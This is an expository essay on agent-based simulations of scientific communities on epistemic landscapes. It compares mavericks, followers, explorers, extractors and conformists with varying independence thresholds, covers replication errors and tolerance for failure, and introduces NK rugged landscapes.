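Alexander and colleagues report no error in the maverick rule, yet their mavericks did worse than the original ones. A hundred mavericks reached a progress of 0.55 after 200 cycles in the 2009 paper but only 0.37 in the reanalysis. Communities of 10, 100 and 200 mavericks originally found both peaks in 80, 37 and 33 cycles on average, but took 121, 54 and 49 in the reanalysis. Alexander and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, because the original times are about two thirds of the later ones at every size.

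Alexander and colleagues may have programmed a different maverick rule from the one in the original code. Under the published rule, a maverick has to step onto an unvisited patch to learn its significance. According to Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's description of the original code, she first checks which neighbouring patches are higher than her own and then picks an unvisited one, so she wastes no steps on the way up. If Alexander and colleagues followed the published rule, their mavericks would have been slower. But this does not explain why their mavericks also visited fewer patches, because stepping onto lower patches and back should increase the number visited.

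Starting positions might also explain the difference. Weisberg and Muldoon scattered their agents singly. Alexander and colleagues describe placing agents in clusters, about 13 for a community of 100, in the simulations that compared swarms with the other strategies, but it is not clear whether they clustered the mavericks as well as the swarms. If they did, many mavericks would have begun by exploring the same neighbourhood, which would reduce their coverage and slow them down. Clustering would also help to explain why ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of the original runs but only 75% of the later ones, since four clusters are more likely than ten separate agents to end up on the same hill. However, ten repaired controls found both peaks every time, and clustering should have hampered them too.

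Running Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation alongside the FreePascal version by Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto would probably settle the matter, but the CoMSES catalogue of agent-based models lists no public code for either. The gap between the two programs' results matters less than the two known errors, because even the original progress figure of 0.55 for 100 mavericks is below the repaired controls' 0.67. The ranking for speed is less certain, because the original mavericks' 37 cycles would be slightly faster than the repaired controls' 42.

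### How the criticism has fared

Neither Weisberg nor Muldoon appears to have published a reply to the 2015 paper. Muldoon returned to the subject in a 2017 chapter, *Diversity, Rationality, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, which discusses how cooperation in science has grown and how scientists move between fields.

Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, accepts that some of the central results of 2009 came from errors in the control and follower rules, but he doubts that finding the peaks is a good test of a community. If every synthetic biologist quickly took up the same kind of computational modelling because it was the most productive approach at the time, the field would have reached its highest peak with no division of labour. He thinks that progress is a better measure of coordination. On the two smooth hills, using that measure does not restore the mavericks'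 lead, since the repaired controls made more progress as well. Alexander and colleagues claim only that this model gives no reason to think cognitive diversity is useful, not that it is useless. They support this claim with separate simulations on rugged landscapes, which the errors in the code do not affect.

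## Explorers and extractors who avoid repeating work

Alexander and colleagues showed that the 2009 simulations give a community no reason to mix research styles. Thoma made the strongest case that mixing does help. She kept the landscape's two hills but changed how the scientists move. In her simulations, a mixture of adventurous and cautious scientists usually made the fastest progress, provided they could see and move beyond the approaches right beside their own. The two papers appeared back to back in a 2015 issue of *Philosophy of Science*.

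### What a follower should do

Thoma's example is a simplified account of the Keynesian revolution that many economists teach. John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936 was a radical departure, but it lacked formal models and concrete policy advice. Younger economists such as John Hicks and Paul Samuelson helped to turn it into a successful research programme. They followed Keynes by doing new work close to his rather than repeating it.

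The followers in Weisberg and Muldoon's model repeat their colleagues' work. Thoma sees no motive for this, since scientists can usually read the results of research similar to their own and would learn nothing more by repeating it.

Some of her evidence came from followers that got stuck because of the coding error. Her objection still holds with the error fixed, because a corrected follower still chooses a colleague's successful patch over a new one.

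Thoma grants that repeating work has benefits, such as exposing errors. She chose to change the follower and leave the rest of the framework alone rather than build those benefits into the model.

Thoma also thought it unrealistic that scientists see and move only one patch at a time. If a round lasts two months, 200 rounds take about 33 years, a plausible lifetime for a specialised field. At that pace, a scientist who sees only the neighbouring patches would not know about research she could be doing herself within four months. This would be like Hicks reading an early paper by Keynes on his own topic without knowing that the *General Theory* existed. Thoma therefore made the range of sight and movement adjustable.

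### The two rules

Both of her types avoid visited patches whenever they can. Explorers move away from other people's work, while extractors work close beside the best of it. When the range covers only the eight neighbouring patches, an explorer chooses her next move as follows:

1. She checks whether colleagues have visited any of the eight.
2. If they have visited none, she climbs using her own results. She keeps going forward as long as her current patch is at least as significant as the last one. Otherwise she goes back and picks a new direction at random.
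3. If they have visited some, she moves to the unvisited patch that is farthest from the nearest of them.
4. If no unvisited patch is left, she moves to a neighbouring patch at random.

An extractor follows these steps:

1. She makes the same check.
2. If colleagues have visited none of the eight, she moves at random to a neighbouring patch that she has not visited herself.
3. If they have visited some, she picks out the most significant of those and moves to the unvisited patch closest to it.
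4. If no unvisited patch is left, she moves to a neighbouring patch at random.

Thoma illustrates both rules with the same set of surrounding patches. The numbers below are the significance of patches that colleagues have visited, and the question marks are unvisited patches.

| ? | ? | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **?** | **scientist** | **0.1** |
| **0.1** | **?** | **0** |

An explorer moves to the top left, where the nearest visited patches are two steps away. Every other unvisited patch shares a side with a visited one. An extractor moves to the top middle, next to the patch worth 0.2.

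For longer ranges, Thoma replaces the eight neighbours with all the patches within a given radius. The radius determines both how far a scientist can see and how far she can jump in one round. Thoma notes that these two distances could differ but does not test them separately, so her results cannot show whether a community gains more from scientists who read widely or from those who retrain easily.

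An extractor doesn't use her own results, so she wanders when she can't see any colleague's work, even if she is on a hill. An explorer climbs, but only when she can't see any colleague's work.

### Measuring discovery by value

Thoma scored each community by the value of what it had found:

share found = (total significance of visited approaches) ÷ (total significance of all approaches)

This differs from epistemic progress, which counts every worthwhile approach equally. The row of twelve approaches in the worked example has a total significance of 15. A scientist who visits approaches 3 and 4 finds 4/15 (27%) of it and one who visits approaches 9 and 10 finds 8/15 (53%), but both score 2/6 on epistemic progress.

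Most published results concern communities of 40 scientists, with 50 runs for each setting. An earlier draft, *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (Thoma, 2013), gives many more figures from what appear to be the same simulations. Neither explorers nor extractors stop at a summit, so almost every community eventually finds nearly everything, and the comparison is mainly about speed.

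### When scientists see only their neighbours

With the range limited to the eight neighbouring patches, pure communities of explorers were fastest for most of the search. The draft reports that after 50 rounds explorers alone had found 14.9% of the total significance, an even mixture 8.3% and extractors alone 1.4%. After 150 rounds, the figures were 67.4%, 59.7% and 29.7%, respectively.

Mixtures caught up only near the end. In the draft, a community with 70% explorers had found 92.2% after 300 rounds, compared with 89.9% for explorers alone. Thoma does not think this small late gain makes up for the slow start, because a research community has reason to want important discoveries early.

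Explorers on their own quickly reached the hills by climbing. Extractors tended to stay near one another's tracks, which all lay on worthless ground early in the search.

### When scientists see further

A mixture did best once the range reached 3, followed by extractors alone and then explorers alone. The advantage was clearest at range 10, the longest that Thoma tested short of letting scientists see and move across the whole grid. The draft gives these averages for the share found at that range:

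| Community of 40 | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractors only | 24.9% | 63.9% | 85.4% |
| 40% explorers, 60% extractors | 42.3% | 77.2% | 93.3% |
| Explorers only | 19.7% | 39.1% | 58.4% |

The accepted paper confirms that an even mixture beat both pure communities at all three times, with p-values below 0.0001. The results of mixtures also varied less between runs. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 for a community with 40% explorers. A funder might value this consistency as much as the higher average, because the same research can't be repeated many times.

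The draft goes further and claims that at range 3 and above, some mixture beat both pure communities at every time sampled. But its figures include one exception. At range 10, explorers alone had found everything after 300 rounds, so no mixture could beat them.

Thoma attributes the effect of range to what extractors can learn from explorers. At range 10, explorers find the hills, and extractors soon gather there and work outwards from the summits. The explorers then move away from the extractors' tracks, towards ground that nobody has examined. With a range of one patch, an extractor can follow a successful explorer only if the explorer passes right beside her, and even then she cannot see where the trail leads.

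In the draft, Thoma attributed the failure of mixtures at short range to fences. Explorers often walk in long straight lines, which an extractor who avoids visited patches and moves one step at a time cannot easily cross. This would be a quirk of a flat grid, with no obvious counterpart in science. For the accepted paper, she let extractors jump over a trail when they seemed to be fenced in, but mixtures still gave no benefit at short range. They also gave no clear benefit at range 2, where scientists can step over a trail, so fences cannot be the whole explanation.

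### How well the explorers explore

At range 10, explorers alone did no better than scientists picking unvisited patches at random, which explains their poor results more simply than a lack of extractors does. Forty scientists who each visit a new patch every round cover 2,000 of the 10,201 patches in 50 rounds, or 19.6% of the grid, and the explorers had found 19.7% of the significance by then. The two figures are 39.2% and 39.1% after 100 rounds, and 58.8% and 58.4% after 150.

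This follows from the explorers' rule, which is to climb only when no colleague's work is within range. A circle with a radius of ten patches covers more than 300 patches, so once the search is under way, it nearly always contains a colleague's track. From then on the explorer only looks for gaps, and she leaves a hill as readily as flat ground. Seeing further slowed explorers down. According to the draft, those limited to neighbouring patches had found 47.0% after 100 rounds, compared with 39.1% at range 10.

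The mixture's large lead over explorers alone is therefore weak evidence for diversity, because few real scientists are as indifferent as explorers to whether their work is going well. Its lead over extractors alone is better evidence, because at range 10 extractors do respond to significance, and replacing 40% of them with explorers still produced a gain of 17 percentage points after 50 rounds. But extractors can't start climbing until a colleague has made a discovery. Neither pure community includes scientists who keep climbing using their own results while also learning from their colleagues'.

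### No single best ratio

The best share of explorers varied with both the range and the time allowed. The figures below come only from the draft. Each cell gives the share of explorers in the community that did best and, in brackets, the significance that community had found.

| Range | After 50 rounds | After 150 rounds | After 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight neighbours | 100% (14.9%) | 100% (67.4%) | 70% (92.2%) |
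| 2 | 100% (13.5%) | 70% (73.5%) | 30% (98.4%) |
| 3 | 80% (15.2%) | 30% (82.9%) | 20% (99.8%) |
| 5 | 30% (21.3%) | 20% (89.2%) | 60% (100%) |
| 10 | 50% (43.2%) | 30% (93.5%) | 80% (100%) |
| Whole grid | 50% (35.9%) | 70% (62.5%) | 90% (78.7%) |

At ranges 2 and 3, a later deadline favours fewer explorers, because more of the remaining work lies on hills that somebody has already found. It favours more explorers when scientists can see and move across the whole grid.

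Thoma warns against relying on the exact numbers. Neighbouring mixtures often differed very little, and results for the same mixture varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 15 percentage points. At ranges 5 and 10, the figures for 300 rounds are almost uninformative because many communities had found almost everything by then. It is safer to conclude that a broad band of mixtures does about equally well at medium range. A funder could not take a target percentage from this table, even if she knew how far the scientists in her field could see.

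### When everyone can see everything

Every community was slower when scientists could see and move across the whole grid than at medium range, though mixtures still did best. With the whole grid in view, all the extractors head for the best discovery so far, so once somebody finds the higher hill, they gather there and neglect the lower one. At medium range, those on the lower hill cannot see the higher one and carry on with useful work. Thoma concludes that a field may benefit if its members are slightly inflexible or uninformed.

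The neglect of the lower hill makes sense, but the size of the slowdown is puzzling. For this test Thoma used a modified explorer rule, under which an explorer looks for an isolated patch anywhere on the grid and moves to a random unvisited one if she finds none. Explorers and extractors should therefore both enter a new patch in almost every round, and forty scientists should visit every patch in about 255 rounds. Yet in the draft the best community had found only 78.7% of the significance after 300 rounds. The draft does not explain this gap, so the harm from too much information is less certain than the benefit of seeing beyond one's neighbours.

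### Explorers get less of the credit

At medium range, explorers helped the community but made fewer valuable discoveries themselves. The accepted paper keeps this finding from the draft and adds that extractors at range 10 were more than four times as productive as explorers. Explorers were ahead only briefly at the start. At shorter ranges they stayed ahead for longer, and when scientists saw only their neighbours, explorers were more productive than extractors.

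Thoma measured productivity by crediting each approach to the type that visited it first, then dividing each type's total by the number of moves it had made. An explorer who discovers a hill gets credit only for the approaches she visits herself, not for those that extractors then find nearby. The measure therefore reflects an explorer's likely publication record better than her value to the field.

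In the draft, Thoma infers that scientists who care only about making significant discoveries will not choose to explore, and that the mixture of explorers and extractors is unlikely to arise without some reward for novelty. She is more cautious in the accepted paper. There she suggests that prestige, grants for novel work and the thrill of trying something new may already attract enough explorers, and she cites the European Research Council's support for high-risk "frontier research". Her model includes no rewards, and its scientists cannot choose their type, so it cannot show how large a reward a community would need or whether existing rewards are too small.

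A different sort of model supports the worry about incentives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated scientists who mostly work on the more promising of two hypotheses and occasionally test the other. When each scientist chose, for her own benefit, how often to test the less promising hypothesis, she left too much of that exploring to others.

### What the result depends on

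Thoma's argument against followers relies on the inherited assumption that no result needs checking. If the first visit to a patch could give a wrong result, a scientist who repeated it might keep her colleagues from gathering in a worthless area, and extractors who never repeat anything might spread an early mistake. Thoma's model shows that imitation without repetition can be useful, but it gives no reason to think that replication is a waste of money.

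Pöyhönen dropped the assumption that one visit uses up an approach. In his model each visit extracts part of the remaining significance, so several scientists can usefully work on the same approach. All 50 scientists can see one another, and they differ in how large a gain they require before moving towards a more successful colleague. This diversity made hardly any difference on a landscape with two smooth hills. When each visit extracted 1% of what remained, a diverse community had extracted 41.1% of the significance after 400 rounds, compared with 40.5% for a community that rarely copied and 40.1% for one that copied readily.

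Pöyhönen's scientists all climb by their own results when they are not following someone, which probably explains much of the difference between his results and Thoma's. Mixing types of scientists adds less when each scientist can already do both jobs. The large benefit in Thoma's model seems to require specialists who each lack an ability that the other type has.

Thoma found the same pattern when she replaced the two hills with three or four, keeping the total significance constant, so her result does not depend on there being exactly two. But the hills were still smooth, which suits extractors very well because the patch next to a good one is nearly always good too. Working beside a colleague's success would be much less rewarding where a small change of method can ruin a promising approach.

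Extractors also have to recognise successful work. Thoma remarks that visionary explorers can't guide others who don't notice their work or don't see its value. Her simulations cover only the failure to notice, because every scientist who can see a result judges it correctly. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that scientists in such models generally agree on what an approach is worth when they have the same evidence. An explorer whose colleagues dispute the value of her results would attract fewer extractors than Thoma's explorers do.

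Thoma compared her mixtures only with communities of all explorers or all extractors. She did not test a community in which everyone explores some of the time. Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy object in *Tolerance for failure unleashes the benefits of cognitive diversity* that, without such a test, the benefit may come from the mixture's average strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens extractors to the swarm scientists of Alexander and colleagues, whose communities searched well without a second type.

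## Is it the mixture or the average level of independence?

Sulik and colleagues suspected that mixtures like Thoma's do well because of their average strategy, and gave an example in the 2021 proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society. Suppose a community of ten does best when two members learn only from their own work and the other eight learn only from colleagues. Its members are 20% independent on average, so ten people who each learned from their own work 20% of the time might do just as well. If so, the community needs moderate independence but not members who differ from one another.

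Sulik and colleagues call the two independent members mavericks and the other eight conformists. But these mavericks ignore their colleagues' work rather than avoid it, so they are more like the controls in the 2009 model than its mavericks, and "individualists" is a better name for them.

Testing the idea requires a model in which independence comes in degrees, and Pöyhönen, who now publishes as Samuli Reijula, had already built one.

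### Discoveries that need many workers

Pöyhönen first made a small change to the 2009 model, so that a scientist who entered an unexplored patch lost ten steps. He measured the average significance of the patches where scientists stood after 200 steps, and found that an even mixture of mavericks and followers did better than mavericks alone. Followers moved faster because they kept to patches that others had already explored. But mixtures with repaired controls in place of the mavericks did slightly better still. The delay from exploring can therefore justify a mixture, but it isn't a reason to prefer scientists who avoid their colleagues' work to scientists who ignore it.

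His own model departs further from the original by letting scientists use up an approach gradually, with the height of a patch falling by the amount a scientist extracts. He found it implausible that a single visit should earn full credit, because this means either that each approach can reveal only one truth or that a scientist always uncovers everything in one step.

Suppose a patch is worth 1,000 units and each step of work extracts 1% of what remains. A scientist gains 10 units in her first step and 9.9 in her second. After 100 steps the patch is still worth 366, and she needs about 460 steps to bring it down to 10. Ten scientists working there together would need about 46 steps each.

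Pöyhönen calls the total that a scientist has extracted her epistemic work:

w = λs₁ + λs₂ + … + λsₜ

Here s₁ to sₜ are the significance of the patch she occupies at each step, and λ is the share she extracts. The community's score is the sum of all the scientists' work.

Under this measure, having one scientist reach each summit is not enough, because two scientists alone would take far too long to work through the hills. Pöyhönen notes that when λ is 1%, a community of 50 can exhaust both hills in 1,000 steps only if its members coordinate.

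*Modeling and Analysis of Scholar Mobility on Scientific Landscape* (2015) describes a separate simulation in which scientists use up topics. Of its four types of scientist, mavericks were the most sensitive to how quickly topics ran out. Fast depletion gives early arrivals a large advantage, and mavericks are more likely to arrive early because they look for topics few others have visited.

### When a colleague is worth following

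Pöyhönen's scientists, who can all see one another's results, follow the same procedure at each step:

1. If her latest step did not lower her significance, the scientist keeps going in the same direction.
2. If it did, she works out how much she would gain by joining each colleague, divided by the number of steps needed to get there. If the best of these figures is above her personal threshold, she heads for that colleague.
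3. If no colleague passes the threshold, she moves towards a neighbouring patch that is higher than her own.
4. If there is no higher neighbour, she stays where she is.

Suppose a scientist has just stepped down onto a patch worth 200 and is considering three colleagues.

| Colleague | Significance of her patch | Distance in steps | Gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 50 | 14 |
| B | 500 | 20 | 15 |
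| C | 210 | 2 | 5 |

With a threshold of 1, the scientist considers any of the three worth joining and moves toward B, who offers the largest gain per step. A has the best approach, but it would take her too long to adopt. With a threshold of 100, she ignores all three and looks for a better approach nearby.

The threshold represents the improvement a scientist expects from working alone. A low threshold makes her a conformist and a high one makes her an individualist. The higher hill in Pöyhönen's simulations is 1,000 units high. An individualist on flat ground with a threshold of 100 would follow a colleague at the summit of that hill only if the colleague were less than ten patches away. A conformist with a threshold of 1 would follow the same colleague from anywhere on the grid.

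Following a colleague can also get a scientist across low parts of the landscape. She reconsiders whenever the ground drops, but by then she is closer to the colleague and would gain more by reaching the colleague's position, so continuing usually looks more worthwhile than before. A scientist who only climbs has no such reason to continue through low ground.

### Easy problems and hard ones

Pöyhönen ran the model on a landscape with two smooth hills, then added small bumps to make it rugged. The bumps stand for dead ends, which are approaches of low value that no small change would improve. He compared three communities: individualists (thresholds close to 100), conformists (thresholds close to 1) and a diverse group with thresholds spread evenly between 1 and 100. The table shows the share of the landscape's significance that each community had extracted after 400 steps, with 200 bumps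 on the rugged landscape.

| Landscape | Share extracted per step | Individualists | Conformists | Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.1% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| Smooth | 1% | 40.5% | 40.1% | 41.1% |
| Smooth | 10% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Rugged | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Rugged | 1% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 12.8% |
| Rugged | 10% | 41.1% | 34.0% | 44.5% |

On the smooth landscape, where the type of community made little difference, individualists spread out and worked on both hills at the same time. Conformists all moved to the higher hill as soon as one of them found it, exhausted it, and only then began searching for the other.

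Ruggedness hurt every community, but at the two slower rates of depletion it hurt individualists most. Individualists climbed the nearest bump and stayed there, while conformists could leave a bump to join a colleague on one of the hills. When each step extracted 1%, conformists did about twice as much work as individualists.

When each step extracted 10%, individualists again did better than conformists. Pöyhönen explains that a few scientists who find the hills by chance can exhaust them without help. Another likely reason is that a scientist stuck on a bump soon wears it down below the ground beside it and can climb away.

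The diverse community came first in only one of the three rugged cases. When each step extracted 1%, which Pöyhönen considered the most interesting case, it did worse than the conformists. An even spread of thresholds contains many strong individualists, and most of them were probably stuck on bumps.

A smaller share of individualists worked better in a longer simulation of 1,000 steps with 100 bumps, where Pöyhönen replaced 10 of the 50 conformists with individualists. The mixed community did clearly better than conformists alone, especially after about 500 steps. By then the conformists had largely exhausted the first hill and had no information about where the second one was, or whether it existed. The bumps made it hard to find, and communities of conformists often never found it. In the mixed community, at least one individualist was usually still working on the second hill, and the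 others could join her.

Pöyhönen found that the best communities contained 10–20% individualists. With more than that, too many scientists got stuck and the community did less work. The same ranking held at every level of ruggedness he tested, although on the more rugged landscapes a few extra individualists could help slightly late in the search.

He concludes that social learning and cognitive diversity help only when the problem is hard enough. On extremely rugged landscapes, however, even diverse communities make little progress, and finding anything significant increasingly depends on luck.

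These results still do not separate the effect of diversity from that of average independence. The average threshold in the successful mixture was about 20.8 (80% of the members at 1 and 20% at 100), and Pöyhönen's article does not report how well 50 scientists would do if each had that threshold. On flat ground, such a scientist would follow a colleague at the higher summit from up to 48 patches away, which covers about 70% of the grid. Scientists in the remaining 30% would not follow that colleague, so some might go on searching elsewhere and find the second hill, even if none of them were strong individualists.

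### Equal averages

Sulik and colleagues adapted Pöyhönen's model to make this kind of comparison. They placed 40 scientists on a 40-by-40 grid of patches with two equally high hills as far apart as possible. They added random unevenness, or noise, at three strengths (1, 6 and 10). As in Pöyhönen's model, scientists gradually used up the approaches they worked on.

Thresholds now ran from 0 to 1, and each community had an average threshold of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. In a uniform community, every scientist had the average threshold. In a mixed community, the program drew each scientist's threshold at random from a distribution with that average. Sulik and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of 400 steps each, with about 100 simulations for each combination of noise, average threshold and community type.

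Mixed and uniform communities performed about equally well. The average threshold made no difference on the nearly smooth landscape, but it mattered when there was more noise. In that case, communities with low averages found one hill, gathered on it and usually missed the other. Communities with averages of 0.5 or more were likely to find both, though raising the average above 0.5 helped little.

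Moderate noise improved the results. On a nearly smooth landscape, the first scientist to start climbing a hill attracted everyone else. On a noisier one, colleagues standing on minor bumps distracted some scientists. This kept the community from converging too early and helped it find the second hill.

Sulik and colleagues concluded that the earlier models had shown the value of moderate nonconformity, not diversity. Their simulation supports this for communities whose members differ modestly, but it does not test the example of two complete individualists and eight complete conformists. On a scale from 0 to 1, the thresholds in that example would have a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with only about 0.09 to 0.15 in the mixed communities they simulated.

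The difference was greatest where a few individualists might have been most useful. When the average threshold was 0.1, each scientist had only a 1 in 512 chance of having a threshold above 0.5, so only about one such community in thirteen would have contained anyone that independent. Sulik and colleagues acknowledge that their mavericks are less extreme than those in earlier models. They defend the choice by arguing that real scientists are unlikely to refuse every lesson from their colleagues, however valuable, and that results had stopped improving near the top of their range.

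Two communities with the same average threshold may also differ in how much they copy. In Pöyhönen's model, a scientist anywhere on flat ground will follow a colleague at the higher summit whether her threshold is 1 or 14. Raising her threshold within that range raises the community's average without changing this decision.

A more direct test would set how often each scientist copies. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) gives every agent the same probability of learning socially at any given time, a rule that would suit this test. A modeller could compare ten agents who each consult their colleagues 80% of the time with eight who always do and two who never do.

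The two models also gave different results on uneven ground. Individualists fell behind on Pöyhönen's rugged landscape, while conformists did worst in the noisier simulations by Sulik and colleagues. This may be partly because no scientist in the later model was a complete individualist. A scientist with no higher ground beside her also stops in Pöyhönen's model, but in the later model, as Sulik and colleagues describe it, she sets off in a random direction, which would help her get off a bump. The later grid was also about five times as crowded, so communities found the first hill easily. Communities with intermediate thresholds might do well in both models, but Pöyhönen's results for rugged landscapes do not include a community in which everybody had the same intermediate threshold.

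### Tolerance for failure

In both models so far, a scientist reconsiders her direction as soon as a step takes her downhill. Sulik and colleagues suspected that this suppressed the benefit of diversity. Scientists who explore on their own often fail, and they cannot reach a distant hill if they abandon every direction at the first downhill step.

For their second simulation, they therefore gave scientists a tolerance for failure, the largest drop in significance that a scientist will accept in one step without reconsidering. In the worked example, the twelve approaches have significance 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 2 and 0, in order. Suppose a scientist starts at approach 2 and heads right. With no tolerance, she reaches approach 4, which has significance 3, then steps to approach 5, which has significance 1, and reconsiders. With nobody to follow, she goes back to approach 4.

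With a tolerance of 2, she accepts the drop of 2 to approach 5 and the drop of 1 to approach 6, then crosses the flat ground and climbs to approach 10, the highest in the row. She reconsiders only when her next step brings a drop of 4. The limit applies to each step separately, so a tolerant scientist can lose a lot in total if the decline is gradual.

Sulik and colleagues tested tolerances of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 in 9,000 simulations. Every scientist in a community had the same tolerance. Its effect depended on the landscape and on how conformist the community was:

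- In uniform communities, tolerance made no notable difference.
- In mixed communities with low average thresholds, it greatly improved results on the two noisier landscapes. The improvement was most striking at an average threshold of 0.1, where uniform communities did poorly at every level of tolerance.
- In mixed communities with high average thresholds, it slightly worsened results on those landscapes.
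- On the nearly smooth landscape, it worsened the results of mixed communities whatever their average threshold.

The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts, without numerical values or significance tests. It describes the improvement in the more conformist communities as a "major boost" and the loss in the more independent ones as a "minor dip".

Sulik and colleagues considered whether tolerance is just a form of independence, since a scientist who reconsiders less often has fewer chances to follow anybody. They argue that if it were, uniform communities would have benefited from it too. This is a good reason to think that tolerance and diversity interact, but it doesn't explain how. They suggest that tolerance lets the rare maverick reach a hill, and conformists can then follow her there. Yet in the communities that benefited most, hardly anyone had a threshold above 0.5.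 The explanation works only if a threshold of 0.2 or 0.3 already makes a scientist independent enough to search where the others do not. Tracking which scientists found the second hill would test this.

The program is also worth checking, because the paper's formula for tolerance contains a mistake. Under the formula, a scientist reconsiders when the change in her significance is less than f, her tolerance, so she would reconsider even after an improvement smaller than f. The paper's explanation in words shows that the limit should be minus f. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, but a single wrong symbol in the code was enough to trap the followers in the 2009 model.

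No independent replication of either model appears to have been published. Pöyhönen put his programs online, along with a Python version of the 2009 model, so anyone trying to replicate his results could start from his code.

### Two different policies

A planner who wants more independent research could fund a few individualists and leave everyone else alone. Or she could make everyone somewhat more independent, for example by letting each grant holder spend a fifth of their time on work that nobody else is doing. The models of Weisberg and Muldoon, Thoma, and Pöyhönen do not show which policy is better, because they did not include a uniform community with the same average independence as the successful mixture.

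The first simulation by Sulik and colleagues suggests that it may not matter much whether a field includes some individualists or all its scientists are somewhat more independent. If the two policies work equally well, the planner can choose between them on practical grounds. She can fund individualists only if she identifies them in advance and is willing to support people whose work may often fail. Making everyone more independent means changing the incentives of the whole field, but no single scientist has to risk a career on an unpopular approach.

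Other researchers also treat general independence and a variety of strategies as separate remedies. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Pérez Velilla, Werling, Smaldino and colleagues (2024) reviewed models from several fields. One remedy they list is to have people search in different ways. Another is behavioural inertia, a reluctance to adopt anyone else's solution unless it is much better than one's own, which resembles giving everybody a higher threshold.

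They argue that both remedies work by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer before the group settles on one. In this account, the diversity that matters is diversity of solutions, which a group of similar people can also maintain. This diversity slows agreement, and it brings little benefit when the problem is simple enough to solve by trial and error.

A planner could also change who hears from whom without changing the scientists themselves. *Group problem solving* (2024) found in simulations that a community of partly isolated groups might balance the need for different ideas against the need for good ones to spread.

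The second simulation by Sulik and colleagues gives a funder some reason to support a variety of researchers, provided the funder also lets them persist when their results get worse. A funder who selects unusual researchers and then cancels their grants after the first poor year would recreate the conditions under which diversity made no difference. The case is strongest for a conformist field working on a hard problem. Even there, the simulation compares mixed and uniform communities with the same average threshold, so it shows that variety and tolerance together can help, but not that they help more than making everyone more independent.

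Evidence from real groups is also mixed. *The Diversity Gap*, an October 2021 journal article by Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, reports that quantitative studies sometimes find that diversity improves a group's results but often find no effect or harm. According to a summary in the NOMIS Foundation's *Diversity discovers better problems, not just better solutions*, benefits are less likely to appear in well-defined tasks such as logic puzzles and pub quizzes, where only knowing the right answer matters. Epistemic landscapes resemble such tasks in that everyone agrees on the value of each approach and the community only has to find the good ones. The models therefore leave out one way unusual researchers might contribute to a real field, by changing their colleagues' minds about which questions are worth asking.

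## Rugged landscapes, where copying a success can fail

Pöyhönen found that learning from others helps only when the problem is hard enough, but copying was unusually safe in his model because a scientist who joined a colleague took over the colleague's whole approach. Real researchers often borrow only one part of an approach, such as an instrument or a statistical test, and whether that part works for them depends on the rest of their approach.

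The NK model represents this dependence directly. Stuart Kauffman and other theoretical biologists developed it in the late 1980s to study how genes work together to produce fitness.

### An approach as a string of choices

In an NK landscape, an approach is a string of N yes-or-no choices, written as 1s and 0s. One choice might be whether to use a certain instrument, and another whether to accept a certain theory. The value of each choice depends on the choice itself and on K of the others. The significance of the whole approach is the average of these values:

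significance = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) ÷ N

Here f₁ is the value of the first choice given the K others that affect it, f₂ is the value of the second, and so on. Each value lies between 0 and 1. Alexander and colleagues print the formula as a plain sum, but the scores they report also lie between 0 and 1, so they must have divided by N.

An approach might involve two choices, method and background theory, each of which affects the value of the other (N = 2, K = 1). For each choice, 0 is the old option and 1 is the new one.

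| Method | Theory | Value of the method | Value of the theory | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A scientist at (0,0), who uses the old method with the old theory, switches to the new method and rises from 0.4 to 0.7. She publishes her success, and a colleague at (0,1), who uses the old method with the new theory, reads about it and makes the same switch. He falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because the new method works badly with the new theory.

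The first scientist is stuck on a local peak, because changing only her method or only her theory would drop her to 0.4 or 0.2. She can reach 0.8 only by changing both at once or by copying her colleague's entire approach. Copying a colleague's whole approach gives the same result the colleague gets, but copying a single change may give a much worse one.

K controls how rugged the landscape is. When K is 0, each choice is good or bad regardless of the others, so there is one peak, and a scientist can reach it by settling her choices one at a time. When K is N − 1, every choice affects every other, and she can't infer anything from an approach's significance about its neighbours, the approaches that differ from it in one choice. With 20 choices, there are 1,048,576 approaches, each with 20 neighbours. At K = 19, each approach has a 1 in 21 chance of being better than all its neighbours, so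 there are about 50,000 local peaks. At intermediate values of K, similar approaches tend to have similar significance, but a scientist who only moves uphill can still get stuck on many local peaks.

### Copying one change at a time

Alexander and colleagues used NK landscapes to test whether scientists gain by learning from one another. They treat each choice as a proposition that a scientist either believes or does not. The proposition may concern high theory or a detail of laboratory technique. Weisberg and Muldoon's grid fits the same framework. It has only two choices, with 101 options each, and its heights change very smoothly from one approach to the next.

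A scientist working alone starts with a random string. In each of 1,000 rounds she picks one belief at random, considers the opposite, and keeps the change if it raises her total. In the social version, the scientists also share their results at the end of every round, and if a change raised one scientist's total, all the others make the same change.

The scientists in the model adopt a new method without testing it first. Alexander and colleagues describe a community in which scientists publish every experiment and "people always trust each other's results". The scientist who fell from 0.8 to 0.2 would have avoided the loss by trying the new method before committing to it. Real laboratories can often run such a trial, but sometimes they have to buy equipment or retrain staff before they can find out whether a change suits them.

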